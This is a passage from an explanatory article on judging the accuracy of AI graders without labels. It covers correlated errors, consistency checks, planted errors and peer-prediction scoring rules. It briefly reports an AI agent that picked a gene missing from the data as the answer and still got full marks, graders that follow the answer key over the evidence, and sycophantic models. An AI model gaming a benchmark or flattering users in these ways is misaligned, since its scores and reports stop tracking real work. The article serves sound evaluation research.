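The third step can produce a different result from a majority vote. Take the three graders above, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and suppose that half of the outputs are good. Grader 1 passes an output and the other two fail it. Grader 1's vote favors "good" by 9 to 1, while the other votes favor "bad" by 4 to 1 and 7 to 3. Multiplying these gives odds of 27 to 28, or a 49% chance that the output is good, whereas a majority vote would just fail it. The multiplication is valid only if the graders err independently, because it counts each vote as separate evidence.

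### Two graders and two populations

Two graders aren't enough for this method. It has to estimate five unknowns, but two pass-or-fail verdicts can combine in only four patterns, which give three independent numbers. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* reports this problem with tests for wound infections. When the researchers modeled only two tests on 93 specimens, very different error rates fitted the results equally well. They could estimate the rates only after adding a third test.

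In 1980, the statisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that a second population can take the place of a third test. Their method applies both tests to two groups of people with different rates of the disease. The second group adds one unknown, its share of sick people, for a total of six. Each group supplies three independent numbers, so there are as many numbers as unknowns.

The groups must have different base rates because the difference shows which grader is better. Suppose two AI graders score patches from two coding systems. 70% of the first system's patches are good and 30% of the second's are, but the evaluator doesn't know this. A grader that is right 90% of the time will pass 66% of the first system's patches and 34% of the second's, a drop of 32 points. A grader that is right 80% of the time will pass 62% and 38%, a drop of 24 points. Let a1 and a2 be each grader's rate of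 right verdicts minus its rate of wrong ones. The ratio of 32 to 24 shows that a1 is four-thirds of a2. The graders agree on 74% of the patches, so a1 × a2 is 0.48, and the only positive values that fit both facts are 0.8 and 0.6. If the two systems were equally good, neither grader's pass rate would change between them, and the second system's patches would add no information about which grader is better.

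Hui and Walter's method also assumes that each test has the same error rates in both groups. This may not hold for AI output, since a weak system's mistakes may be easier to spot than a strong system's.

### When two graders make the same mistakes

All of these methods rely on conditional independence. Suppose it fails because graders 1 and 2 are built on similar models and tend to make mistakes on the same outputs. Each grader is as accurate as before, but graders 1 and 2 are now both wrong on 8% of the outputs instead of 2%. They agree with each other on 86% of the outputs instead of 74%, and each agrees with grader 3 as often as before.

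E12 is now 0.72, and the formula gives a1² = 0.72 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.96.

| | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if graders 1 and 2 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| Grader 2 | 80% | 80% | 87% |
| Grader 3 | 70% | 70% | 66% |

The estimated accuracies rise for the two graders that err together and fall for the one that errs on its own, which also makes the final verdicts overconfident. If half of the outputs are good, and graders 1 and 2 pass an output that grader 3 fails, the inflated accuracies imply a probability of more than 99% that the output is good, when the true probability is 81%.

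Nothing in the three graders' verdicts would reveal the mistake, because the wrong accuracies reproduce the agreement rates exactly. If graders 1 and 2 had agreed on 88% of the outputs, the formula would have given grader 1 an accuracy above 100%, and that impossible result would have shown that something was wrong.

Adding a fourth grader can reveal that some graders share errors, but not necessarily which ones. Suppose the fourth is right 75% of the time and errs independently of the others. Applying the formula to graders 1, 3 and 4 gives grader 1 an accuracy of 90%, but applying it to graders 1, 2 and 3 gives 99%, so at least two graders must share errors. In truth, graders 1 and 2 share errors, and the four accuracies are 90%, 80%, 70% and 75%. Another possible explanation is that graders 3 and 4 share errors and the accuracies are 99%, 87%, 66% and 70%. If half of the outputs are good,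 both explanations predict the same votes, however many outputs the graders score. To choose between them, an evaluator needs outside information, such as which graders come from the same company. A later section covers a general proof that scores alone can't identify shared error.

Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades, because they often have to evaluate tests for diseases they can't diagnose with certainty. They call these methods *latent class models*, since the patient's true condition is latent, or hidden. In 2004, Paul Albert and Lori Dodd published a warning about relying on them. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a discussion of how to evaluate tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, this line of research found that estimated error rates differ substantially depending on how a model represents the dependence between tests. With ten or fewer tests,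 it is usually very hard to tell from the data which form of dependence is right.

*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends that researchers specify in advance which tests are dependent, based on how they work. For instance, two blood tests that measure the same molecule will probably share some errors. Assuming independence may be reasonable in other cases. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* found no convincing evidence of correlated errors among different laboratory methods for reading the same genetic variant. Independence is harder to defend for AI graders, because models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text.

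### Ranking models with unequal graders

Several papers from 2026 adapt these methods to AI graders. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, address graders of unequal quality. Their method ranks AI models from many head-to-head comparisons. It gives each model a quality score, s, and each grader a *discrimination* parameter, γ, for how sharply it responds to differences in quality. The probability that grader k prefers model i to model j is

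1 / (1 + exp(−γk × (si − sj)))

The method finds the scores and parameters that best fit all the verdicts. In one test, the estimated γ was 3.5 for the grader Kimi K2 and 0.05 for a version of DeepSeek-R1. If one model scores a point higher than another, Kimi K2 should prefer it 97% of the time and the DeepSeek grader 51% of the time, so the DeepSeek grader's votes hardly affect the ranking.

On Chatbot Arena comparisons, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with a ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.970 when every grader counted equally. In simulations, treating graders equally produced wrong scores, and the estimated uncertainty of those scores shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

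Xu and colleagues still assume that graders err independently, and they leave shared biases to future work. They also note that γ measures how well a grader discriminates relative to the ranking the method infers, not to objective correctness. If most graders on a panel favor long answers, the inferred ranking will partly reflect length. A grader that ignores length will then disagree with the ranking more often and lose influence, like grader 3 in the example above.

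### Hidden common causes

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to model such shared biases directly. It treats each grader's score as the result of the output's true quality and one or more *confounders*, which are other features, such as length or style, that influence several graders at once. The method measures how the graders' scores rise and fall together, then separates direct links between particular graders from a few hidden factors that affect many of them. One of these factors should be quality and the rest confounders, and the method uses the quality factor to combine the scores.

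Zhao and colleagues tested it with 11 to 20 small AI graders on 12 datasets, treating existing labels, many of them human ratings, as the truth. On the six datasets with numerical scores, its average error was 5% to 33% lower than a simple average of the graders. The other six involved classifications or preferences, and the version designed for such data beat all seven older methods on five of them. One of those older methods, Dawid and Skene's, beat a majority vote on three of these six datasets but was 15 percentage points less accurate than the vote on two others.

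The researchers also gave the graders fake answers that contained only a stock phrase or a punctuation mark. Some AI graders mark these as correct, which is a good example of a shared error. A majority vote accepted 67% of the answers that read "Thought process:", while CARE accepted none. But CARE accepted 37% of those that read "Solution", compared with 56% for the majority vote.

CARE identifies quality among the hidden factors by assuming that it causes the strongest shared variation in the scores. If the graders respond more strongly to length than to quality, the method will identify length as quality. It also needs graders to differ in what they respond to. If the effect of length relative to quality were the same for every grader, the method could not separate the two. When the assumption about quality is in doubt, Zhao and colleagues suggest having people rate a small set of items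 and choosing the factor that best matches their ratings. This is a sensible safeguard, but it requires some labels, and the main attraction of the approach was that it needed none.

### Direct links between graders

Another option is to model the dependence between each pair of graders. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. It has a term for each grader's tendency to pass an output and a term for each pair's tendency to pass it together. If two graders nearly always vote alike regardless of the truth, the model can count their agreement as little more than one vote. In the most flexible version, the pair terms can differ between good and bad outputs.

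Balasubramanian and colleagues show that knowing each grader's error rates isn't enough to combine their votes correctly. In a constructed example with three graders, a method that assumes graders err independently puts the chance that an output belongs to one of two classes at 97%, even with every grader's correct error rates. The true chance is 4%, because two of the graders almost always vote together, and on this output they split. The example is artificial, since those two graders are usually wrong. But the researchers also prove that in some cases where every grader is better than chance, a vote that assumes independence still gets a fixed share of outputs wrong however many graders are added, so Condorcet's conclusion that large groups approach certainty doesn't hold.

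On real data, they combined six AI graders, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Flexible model of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

These gains are substantial, but the researchers tuned the model's settings by hand for the best performance, which may have required labels that a real user wouldn't have. They also haven't yet proved that their fitting procedure finds the right model.

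The method assumes that graders' votes depend on each other only in pairs, and it needs enough graders to estimate all the pairwise links. With six graders, the flexible version has 43 unknowns and the votes give 63 independent numbers. With three, it has 13 unknowns and only seven numbers, so it couldn't have corrected the three-grader example above without outside information. The method also assumes that the two groups it sorts outputs into are the good ones and the bad ones. If the votes divide more cleanly between long and short answers, the model may sort by length instead. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest checking the model's predictions on a small labeled set.

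### When to stop asking more graders

If graders share a persistent bias, another grader's approval may add no information. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, give the example of an annotator who prefers the longer of two answers. If the developer asks two AI graders in turn whether that choice is right, and both also favor long answers, both will approve. Yang and colleagues prove that a method treating such approvals as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

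Their method allows for two possibilities, that the label is right or that it is wrong but supported by a shared bias. When further approvals can't distinguish between them, the method can request a new label from scratch or refer the item for a final decision. In tests where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, considering the two possibilities jointly reduced the combined cost of errors and checking by an average of 4.65%, compared with estimating the chance of error and the chance of bias separately. The method assumes that users already know how common the bias is and how strongly it affects each kind of check. Estimating those figures generally requires items whose correct labels are already known.

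## Third view: contradictions and planted errors can expose a bad grader

The methods in the previous section estimate how accurate graders are, but they require assumptions about the graders' errors or some items with known answers. A contradiction reveals an error without either. If a grader ranks answer A above answer B, then ranks B above A when they appear in the opposite order, at least one of its verdicts is wrong, whichever answer is better.

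A *consistency check* looks for contradictions like this one. A *planted error* is a fault that someone inserts on purpose, so the evaluator knows in advance what the grader should find. An evaluator can use either one while knowing much less about the subject than the grader does. Someone who can't follow a proof can still see that a grader accepted it in one run and rejected it in the next, or missed a deliberately broken step.

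Contradictory verdicts are evidence of error that is hard to dispute. If a question has one right answer, at least one of two contradictory verdicts must be wrong.

### Repeated runs

The simplest check is to run the same grader twice. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three AI graders judge the same items three times with the same instructions. On MT-Bench conversations, the most repeatable grader, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha across its runs was 0.56, compared with 0.27 and 0.51 for the other two graders.

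Developers can remove most of this variation by switching off random sampling, so that the model always gives its most likely verdict. This reduces contradictions without making the grader more accurate. When the graders checked news summaries for factual errors, Qwen 3's accuracy averaged 79.4% for a single run with sampling and was 79.2% without it. Taking the majority verdict of three varied runs raised accuracy to 80.6%. Switching off sampling also hides the variation that shows the items on which the grader's verdict is uncertain.

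How much freedom a grader has also affects its consistency. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) studied an exercise in which a referee sets the odds that a player's action will succeed and a die roll settles the outcome. Two AI referees, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruled twice on 378 actions, using the same die rolls both times. The second run changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when the referees could only adjust odds from a rulebook, and 14% to 16% when they set the odds themselves.

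Such changes can largely cancel out in a total. Replacing the rulebook with a panel of four AI referees reversed 40 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only eight, because 24 outcomes went one way and 16 the other. Epstein notes that none of this shows which rulings were right.

### Swapped order and cycles

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of two answers affects a model's verdict. They used 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same requirements, so the right verdict was always a tie. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, chose the same position in both orders for 58 pairs, which meant it contradicted itself each time. Qwen 2.5 14B did so for 32 pairs. For another 27, it chose the same answer in both orders. Swapping the order couldn't reveal that these verdicts were also wrong, and the researchers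 knew only because they had written the answers to be equally good.

Larger models often do better. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found a position bias of at most 0.04, where 0 means no bias.

With three answers, a grader can also contradict itself by ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. If quality is a single scale, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong. Gupta and Kumar, in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for such cycles in AI graders' comparisons of news summaries. The average violation rate was only 0.8% to 4.1%, yet 33% to 67% of the documents had at least one cycle. A low rate can affect many documents because each document can have many groups of three summaries. Eight summaries form 56 such groups, so a rate of 2% would produce about one cycle per document on average.

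*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews research reporting that weaker graders tend to produce more cycles. But a grader that produces fewer cycles isn't always more accurate. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that graders produced more cycles when they reasoned step by step before comparing two answers, even though their verdicts became more accurate.

### Length and style

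A grader's verdict shouldn't change when someone alters an answer's length or layout without changing its content. Soumik found that style mattered far more than position. The five graders' style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favor of formatted text over plain prose. Three graders favored longer answers, by up to 0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored shorter ones, at −0.12. All five chose a complete answer over a truncated one 88% to 100% of the time, so they weren't judging by word count alone.

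A text's formatting can affect its grade. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) added blank lines, extra spaces and indentation to texts that four AI graders had to score. On two of the three collections they tested this way, these changes disrupted the grades more than rewording the text did. They used only ten texts from each collection, so the results are weak evidence about any one grader.

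### Checking systems that outperform people

Consistency checks are especially useful when nobody is good enough to grade a system's individual decisions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a general method of asking a system questions whose right answers must be related in a known way, then checking whether its answers follow that rule. For example, a team must survive the group stage to win the World Cup, so its chance of surviving can't be lower than its chance of winning. A forecaster that breaks this rule has made at least one bad forecast, though the rule doesn't show which.

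They tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any person. It scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a board has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating or reflecting it makes no difference to the game, so the score should stay the same. The score changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 random positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. An amateur who doesn't know who is winning can still see that those scores can't all be right.

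Such failures were rare, and Leela still plays at a superhuman level. A contradiction proves that a particular judgment is wrong, but not that the system is bad overall. Rare failures can also take a lot of searching to find. An algorithm that looked for positions likely to cause trouble found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

The same approach works where the truth is unavailable for other reasons. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime on release. But adding a crime to a suspect's record shouldn't make release more likely. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early chatbot model, to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, the model refused bail at first but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's record worse.

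### Consistent forecasts and accurate forecasts

Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-4's forecasts. They asked it for the probability of an event and of its opposite, which should total 100%. In 10.9% of these pairs, the total was off by more than 20 percentage points. Instructing GPT-4 to consider both questions together cut this to 2.9% but didn't make it more consistent in general, since its failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

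Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, using questions that had already resolved. They ran ten consistency checks and measured inconsistency on each by how much profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For example, suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning the same election. A bettor could sell the forecaster, for 60 cents each, one ticket that pays $1 if the Democrats win and another that pays $1 if the Republicans win. The bettor would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

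The actual measure uses a market in which errors count more when forecasts are near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite add up to 110% and score about 0.01. Forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, which is also ten points from 100%, but they score about 0.06.

The researchers tested eight AI models, some with and some without step-by-step reasoning, and compared their inconsistency with their *Brier scores*. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In the table, a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

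| Check | Rule | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Chance of A × chance of B if A happens = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | Chances of A and not-A add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. The negation check was misleading on the news questions, where the more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical noise, did better when the researchers combined all ten checks, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

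Better models may be better at everything, including consistency. The same forecasters' error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, only a little below the betting measure's 0.62 and 0.49. Some of the link therefore probably reflects general ability. The sample of forecasters was also small, and the researchers excluded those that did worse than answering 50% every time.

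The link between consistency and accuracy also weakened when the researchers tried to use it. They built a forecaster that adjusted its probabilities until a bettor could no longer profit from them. It became more consistent on the checks it used, but it didn't reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. Consistency is therefore more informative about forecasters that nobody has adjusted to pass the checks.

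### Alarms from disagreement alone

Disagreement between graders can also prove that at least one of them is unreliable. Suppose two graders each pass or fail the same 100 outputs and disagree on 30. Exactly one grader is wrong on each of those 30, so they make at least 30 errors between them. If each were right at least 90% of the time, they would make at most 20. So at least one is right less than 90% of the time, whatever the right verdicts are.

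*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into a general test. The user sets a standard that every grader should meet. The method then goes through every possible tally of right answers (how many items have each one) and checks whether all the graders could have met the standard, given their verdicts. If no tally allows this, at least one grader fails the standard. Unlike Dawid and Skene's algorithm, the method doesn't assume that graders err independently.

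His worked example is wrong, however. It uses 25 pairs of MT-Bench answers that GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors had each marked as a win for the first answer, a win for the second or a tie. To meet the standard, a grader has to be right more than half of the time on each of these three outcomes. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that GPT-4 and the panel can't both meet it, but his published counts show that they can. They agreed on 16 pairs: three wins for the first answer, ten for the second and three ties. If those 16 verdicts are right and the second answer is better in the other nine pairs, one grader is right on 10 of the 19 wins for the second answer and the other on 18, and both are right on all the ties and wins for the first answer. Both could therefore meet the standard, so the alarm should not have gone off.

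The reasoning behind the method is still sound, as the case of 100 outputs shows. But an alarm doesn't show which grader is at fault, and the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the graders are good, because two graders that agree on all 100 outputs could both be wrong on every one.

### A floor on shared mistakes

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how to catch some of the mistakes that go unnoticed when graders agree. They ask each grader separately about a claim and its *complement*, chosen so that exactly one is true. In one pair, the claims are that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A grader can respond to a pair in four ways.

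| True claim | False claim | What an evaluator who doesn't know the truth can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Rejects | The grader is consistent |
| Rejects | Accepts | The grader is consistent |
| Accepts | Accepts | The grader has made an error |
| Rejects | Rejects | The grader has made an error |

*False agreement* occurs when two graders both accept the same false claim. If both graders accept both claims in a contradictory pair, they must have accepted the false one, even if we don't know which it is. The share of pairs where both graders accept both claims is the *consistency floor*. The rate of false agreement can't be lower than this floor, which we can measure without labels or any assumption about how the graders' errors are related.

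Gorbett and colleagues give an example with 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false. Two graders both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so the rate of false agreement is 10%. In six of these pairs, both graders also accept the true claim. Even someone who knows nothing about the subject can tell that the graders are wrong in these six, which puts a floor of 6% on the rate. In the other four, the graders accept the false claim and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues call this a *flip*.

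No calculation based on the verdicts alone can detect the four flips, because the same verdicts could also have come from correct grading. If the other claim in one of those pairs had been the true one, the verdicts would be the same, but both graders would be right.

The verdicts also set a ceiling on the rate of false agreement. Suppose that in 80 of the 100 pairs, including the four flips, both graders accept exactly one claim in common. An evaluator who doesn't know the truth can't rule out that the accepted claim is false in all 80, so the rate of false agreement could be anywhere from 6% to 86%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that nobody can narrow this range without assuming something about which claims are true. When they tested real models' yes-or-no answers, the median ceiling was between 71% and 94%, depending on the dataset, which is too high to be of much use.

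The floor was more informative, certifying 30% to 78% of the false agreements after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes. But it works best on graders that contradict themselves often. If a developer trains two graders to answer complementary claims consistently, nearly all of their remaining errors will be flips, and the floor will be close to zero no matter how often they are wrong together.

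The guarantee also requires that exactly one statement in each pair be true. "The drug helps some patients" and "the drug harms some patients" can both be true, so graders that accept both may have made no mistake. Pairs that meet this requirement are easy to write for arithmetic but harder to write for the open-ended output that people most need help grading.

### Planted errors

Planted errors can catch a grader that is consistently wrong, because the evaluator knows what the verdict should be. Dev and colleagues edited 16 records of AI agents at work so that each one broke the grading rules. Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 11 of the violations, and the other three graders recognized 14 each. Claude Opus 4.5 was right about 15 of another 16 records, which were edited to follow the rules, so its errors were mostly lenient. An AI model made the first edits, but people had to correct 14 of the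 16 records meant to contain violations.

A company can also use planted errors to check that it hasn't made its graders too lenient. MagicSchool sells AI tools to schools and uses AI graders to flag faulty output for its analysts. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed the analysts. A second AI grader failed to confirm 94% of 140,000 flags. When a supplier updated the model behind one grader, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although MagicSchool's products hadn't become less accurate.

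The team rewrote the grading instructions to flag only clear failures, chose a model for each of 21 graders, and had many of them grade each output up to five times. A grader raised a flag only if it found a fault in every run. This reduces false alarms but can miss real faults. If a grader has a 90% chance of detecting a fault in each independent run, it will detect the fault in all five runs only 59% of the time.

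To guard against this, the team wrote 570 examples of egregious failures, such as mishandling a student in crisis, and had people confirm each one. They also ran the graders on 2,482 ordinary and difficult test cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 test cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 (0.6%) | 43 (48.9%) |
| Share of egregious failures caught, by grader | 73.3% to 100% | 100% |

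The graders raised far fewer flags and still caught every planted failure. This is good evidence that the changes helped, but the exact figures are less certain. The team tuned the graders on the same test cases it used to measure them, and it checked the earlier flags less thoroughly than the later ones. Some graders were tested on as few as 12 planted failures, and catching all 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as about 74%. The planted failures were also deliberately obvious, so catching them doesn't show how many subtle faults the graders miss.

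In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026), Zhang and Li changed data to test whether grades depend on evidence. They took 18 biology questions from a benchmark in which AI agents analyze data on individual cells. For each question, they made one version of the data with the evidence intact, one with it removed and one with it reversed so that it supported a different answer. They checked every edit with a statistic chosen in advance. These checks also showed that four of the 22 questions they first considered had official answers that the original data didn't support.

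The Claude agents Zhang and Li tested got 95% of the answers right with the original data. After they removed the evidence, the benchmark still gave those agents 77% of the credit. In one run, the data no longer included the gene that was the official answer. The agent noticed the gene was missing, chose it anyway as "the only option left" and received full marks.

When the data was reversed to point to a different answer, graders usually gave a higher score to an agent that ignored the data than to one that followed it. A grader that rewards the use of evidence should favor the agent that followed the data, and one that scored at random would favor it half of the time. The benchmark's own scoring favored it only 11% of the time, counting ties as half. Two AI graders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, read a summary of each analysis and did no better, at 12% and 10%.

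These graders had the original answer key and hadn't been told that the data had changed. The low scores therefore show that they followed the key, not that they couldn't assess the analysis. When Zhang and Li told them to grade whether the answer followed from the data, both figures rose above 70%. An agent may also have good reason to distrust data that contradict well-established biology, although most of the agents that kept the original answer didn't mention a conflict.

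### Consistent and wrong

Failing one of these tests proves that a grader has made an error, but a grader that passes them all can still be inaccurate. For example, a grader that always prefers the shorter of two answers gives the same verdict every time, ignores the order of the answers and never produces a cycle, because lengths form a single scale. Only a test that varies length or plants a fault in the shorter answer would expose it, and someone has to think to run it. Real graders can have similar biases, such as the position bias that Norman and colleagues found in their most repeatable grader.

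Usami and colleagues compared graders' consistency with their accuracy. To test consistency, they showed graders two identical copies of an answer, where the only right verdict is a tie. Under strict instructions, Qwen 2.5 32B called a tie on all 102 pairs. Under the same instructions, it picked the better of two different answers only 59% of the time, with ties counting as misses. A grader that called everything a tie would pass the first test but never pick the better answer. With less strict instructions, Qwen picked the better answer 82% of the time and still called a tie on every identical pair.

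Repeated mistakes can even make a grader look more reliable. In Zhu's experiment with science answers, Claude Haiku 4.5's errors clustered on certain questions and answers, and its reliability coefficient was 0.52. If it had made errors at the same rates but at random, the coefficient would have been about 0.47. Zhu concludes that items with known answers are needed to find out how often a grader is right and whether it is too lenient or too harsh.

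## Fourth view: scoring rules can make honest grading pay

The first three approaches look for errors in verdicts a grader has already made. The fourth changes what the grader gains from each verdict. Graders who earn the same for careless and careful work have little reason to read closely, and some will avoid harsh verdicts to be kind.

When the outcome will eventually be known, a standard solution is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters their best expected score for reporting what they believe. One example is the Brier score, where lower scores are better. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.25 for saying 90%.

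Supporters of the fourth view argue that a similar rule can work without an outcome if it scores graders against each other. Careful graders of the same item respond to the same facts, so an honest report from one helps predict the others' reports. A rule that rewards this predictive value can make honest reporting a grader's best strategy, even on questions that nobody will ever settle, though an honest grader can still be mistaken. The rule can also reward effort, because a grader who hasn't read the item has nothing informative to report.

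### Why paying for agreement rewards the safe answer

The simplest scheme pays two graders whenever they agree. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, explained why this fails. Suppose half of a shop's products are high quality and give 85% of buyers a good experience, while the other half are low quality and give 45% of buyers a good experience. A buyer who has a bad experience will think less of the product, but she should still expect a 54% chance that the next buyer has a good one. If the shop pays her for matching the next review, she should report a good experience even though hers was bad.

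The same problem arises when most AI outputs are acceptable. A grader who finds a subtle fault may expect others to miss it, and would then expect to score highest under a rule that rewards agreement by not reporting it.

Miller and colleagues' solution is *peer prediction*. The buyer still reports only her experience, but the shop converts her report into a forecast of the next one. A "good" report implies a 71% chance that the next buyer will report a good experience, and a "bad" report implies 54%. The shop then scores this forecast with a proper scoring rule, which in their example is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what the next buyer actually reports. Scores closer to zero are better. A buyer who had a bad experience expects a score of −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies, because the lie produces a forecast that she believes is too high.

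Being honest is her best strategy only if she expects the next buyer to be honest too. The shop also has to know how often each kind of product pleases buyers, and buyers have to share its assumptions. An evaluator of AI output rarely has such figures. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways around this: asking the graders for the missing information, or having each of them grade many items.

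### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec took the first route in 2004 with a method called the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. The answer then earns

information score = log(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric one. A second score rewards accurate predictions. If 30% of graders fail a proposal but they predicted on average that 20% would, "fail" earns log(0.30/0.20), or 0.41. "Pass" earns log(0.70/0.80), or −0.13, even though most graders chose it. The rule favors answers that are more common than people predicted.

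Honest answers get higher expected scores because people reasonably treat their own experience as evidence about other people's. In the shop example, a buyer with a bad experience expects 46% of other buyers to have had one too, but a buyer with a good experience expects only 29%. The first buyer should therefore expect the average prediction to be below 46%, and so expect "bad" to be more common than predicted. With a large group of honest buyers, she can expect a score of about 0.15 for reporting "bad" and −0.19 for "good".

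*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. One-third of the items were invented. Claims to recognize invented items scored badly, and people whose pay depended on their scores made fewer such claims.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the score as a training reward to discourage language models from telling users what they want to hear. According to the paper, honesty is rewarded only in a large enough group, and the necessary size depends on beliefs the organizer doesn't know. The incentive also weakens if everyone already knows how common each answer is, or if people give the same answer for different reasons. The latter is a concern for language models, which can reach the same answer through different reasoning.

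### The many-task rule

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, wanted to reward graders for effort as well as honesty. Their approach uses many items and doesn't ask for predictions. In its simplest form, two graders earn

score = agreement on the same item − agreement across different items

The second term compares one grader's verdict on one item with the other grader's verdict on a different item. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of items at random. On the same item, they agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. They also agree 82% of the time across different items, so they earn nothing.

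The rule also removes the advantage of always giving the safe answer. In the earlier example of 100 outputs, the AI grader would score 4.4 points, which is its 88% agreement with the human minus the 83.6% expected by chance. If it had passed everything without reading, its agreement would have risen to 90%, but it would have scored zero because its grades would also have matched the human's grades on other outputs 90% of the time. The many-task score is the numerator of kappa, so the rule in effect rewards agreement beyond chance.

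Two graders who both swapped "pass" and "fail" on every item would earn as much as two honest graders. The rule rewards informative verdicts, but it depends on graders using the labels as intended.

Scales with more than two grades need a more general version. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) provides one. No equilibrium pays more than honest reporting, and any strategy of grading without examining the items pays less. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), the designer must know which pairs of grades tend to occur together. For example, a 4 from one grader may make a 5 from another more likely than usual. With enough items, the designer can estimate these relationships from the grades.

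### Reciprocal scoring

Some questions, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, resolve too late for any prize to depend on the answer. For these, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong track records into two groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question well should expect its median to be close to the truth, so the best entry is the forecaster's own honest estimate.

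This reasoning fails if everyone expects everyone else to be lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all enter zero, a figure from a quick search or the result of serious modeling, and nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. If they know that one of them always does the serious modeling, and that anyone who does it will get the same answer, only the third option is stable. This is one reason to recruit people with good records on questions that did resolve.

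Private information is another problem, because a forecaster who finds an obscure but important article has an incentive to ignore it if the other group won't see it. Large groups reduce this risk. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%.

Karger and colleagues compared the method with scoring against real outcomes, using ten questions that would resolve within weeks, such as the price of oil and the number of COVID-19 cases in India on June 30, 2021. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and offered each group five $100 prizes. Scores in the table are in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower scores mean smaller errors.

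| How people could win | Median error, best guess | Median error, full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw (control) | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to a panel of top forecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Closeness to the actual outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |

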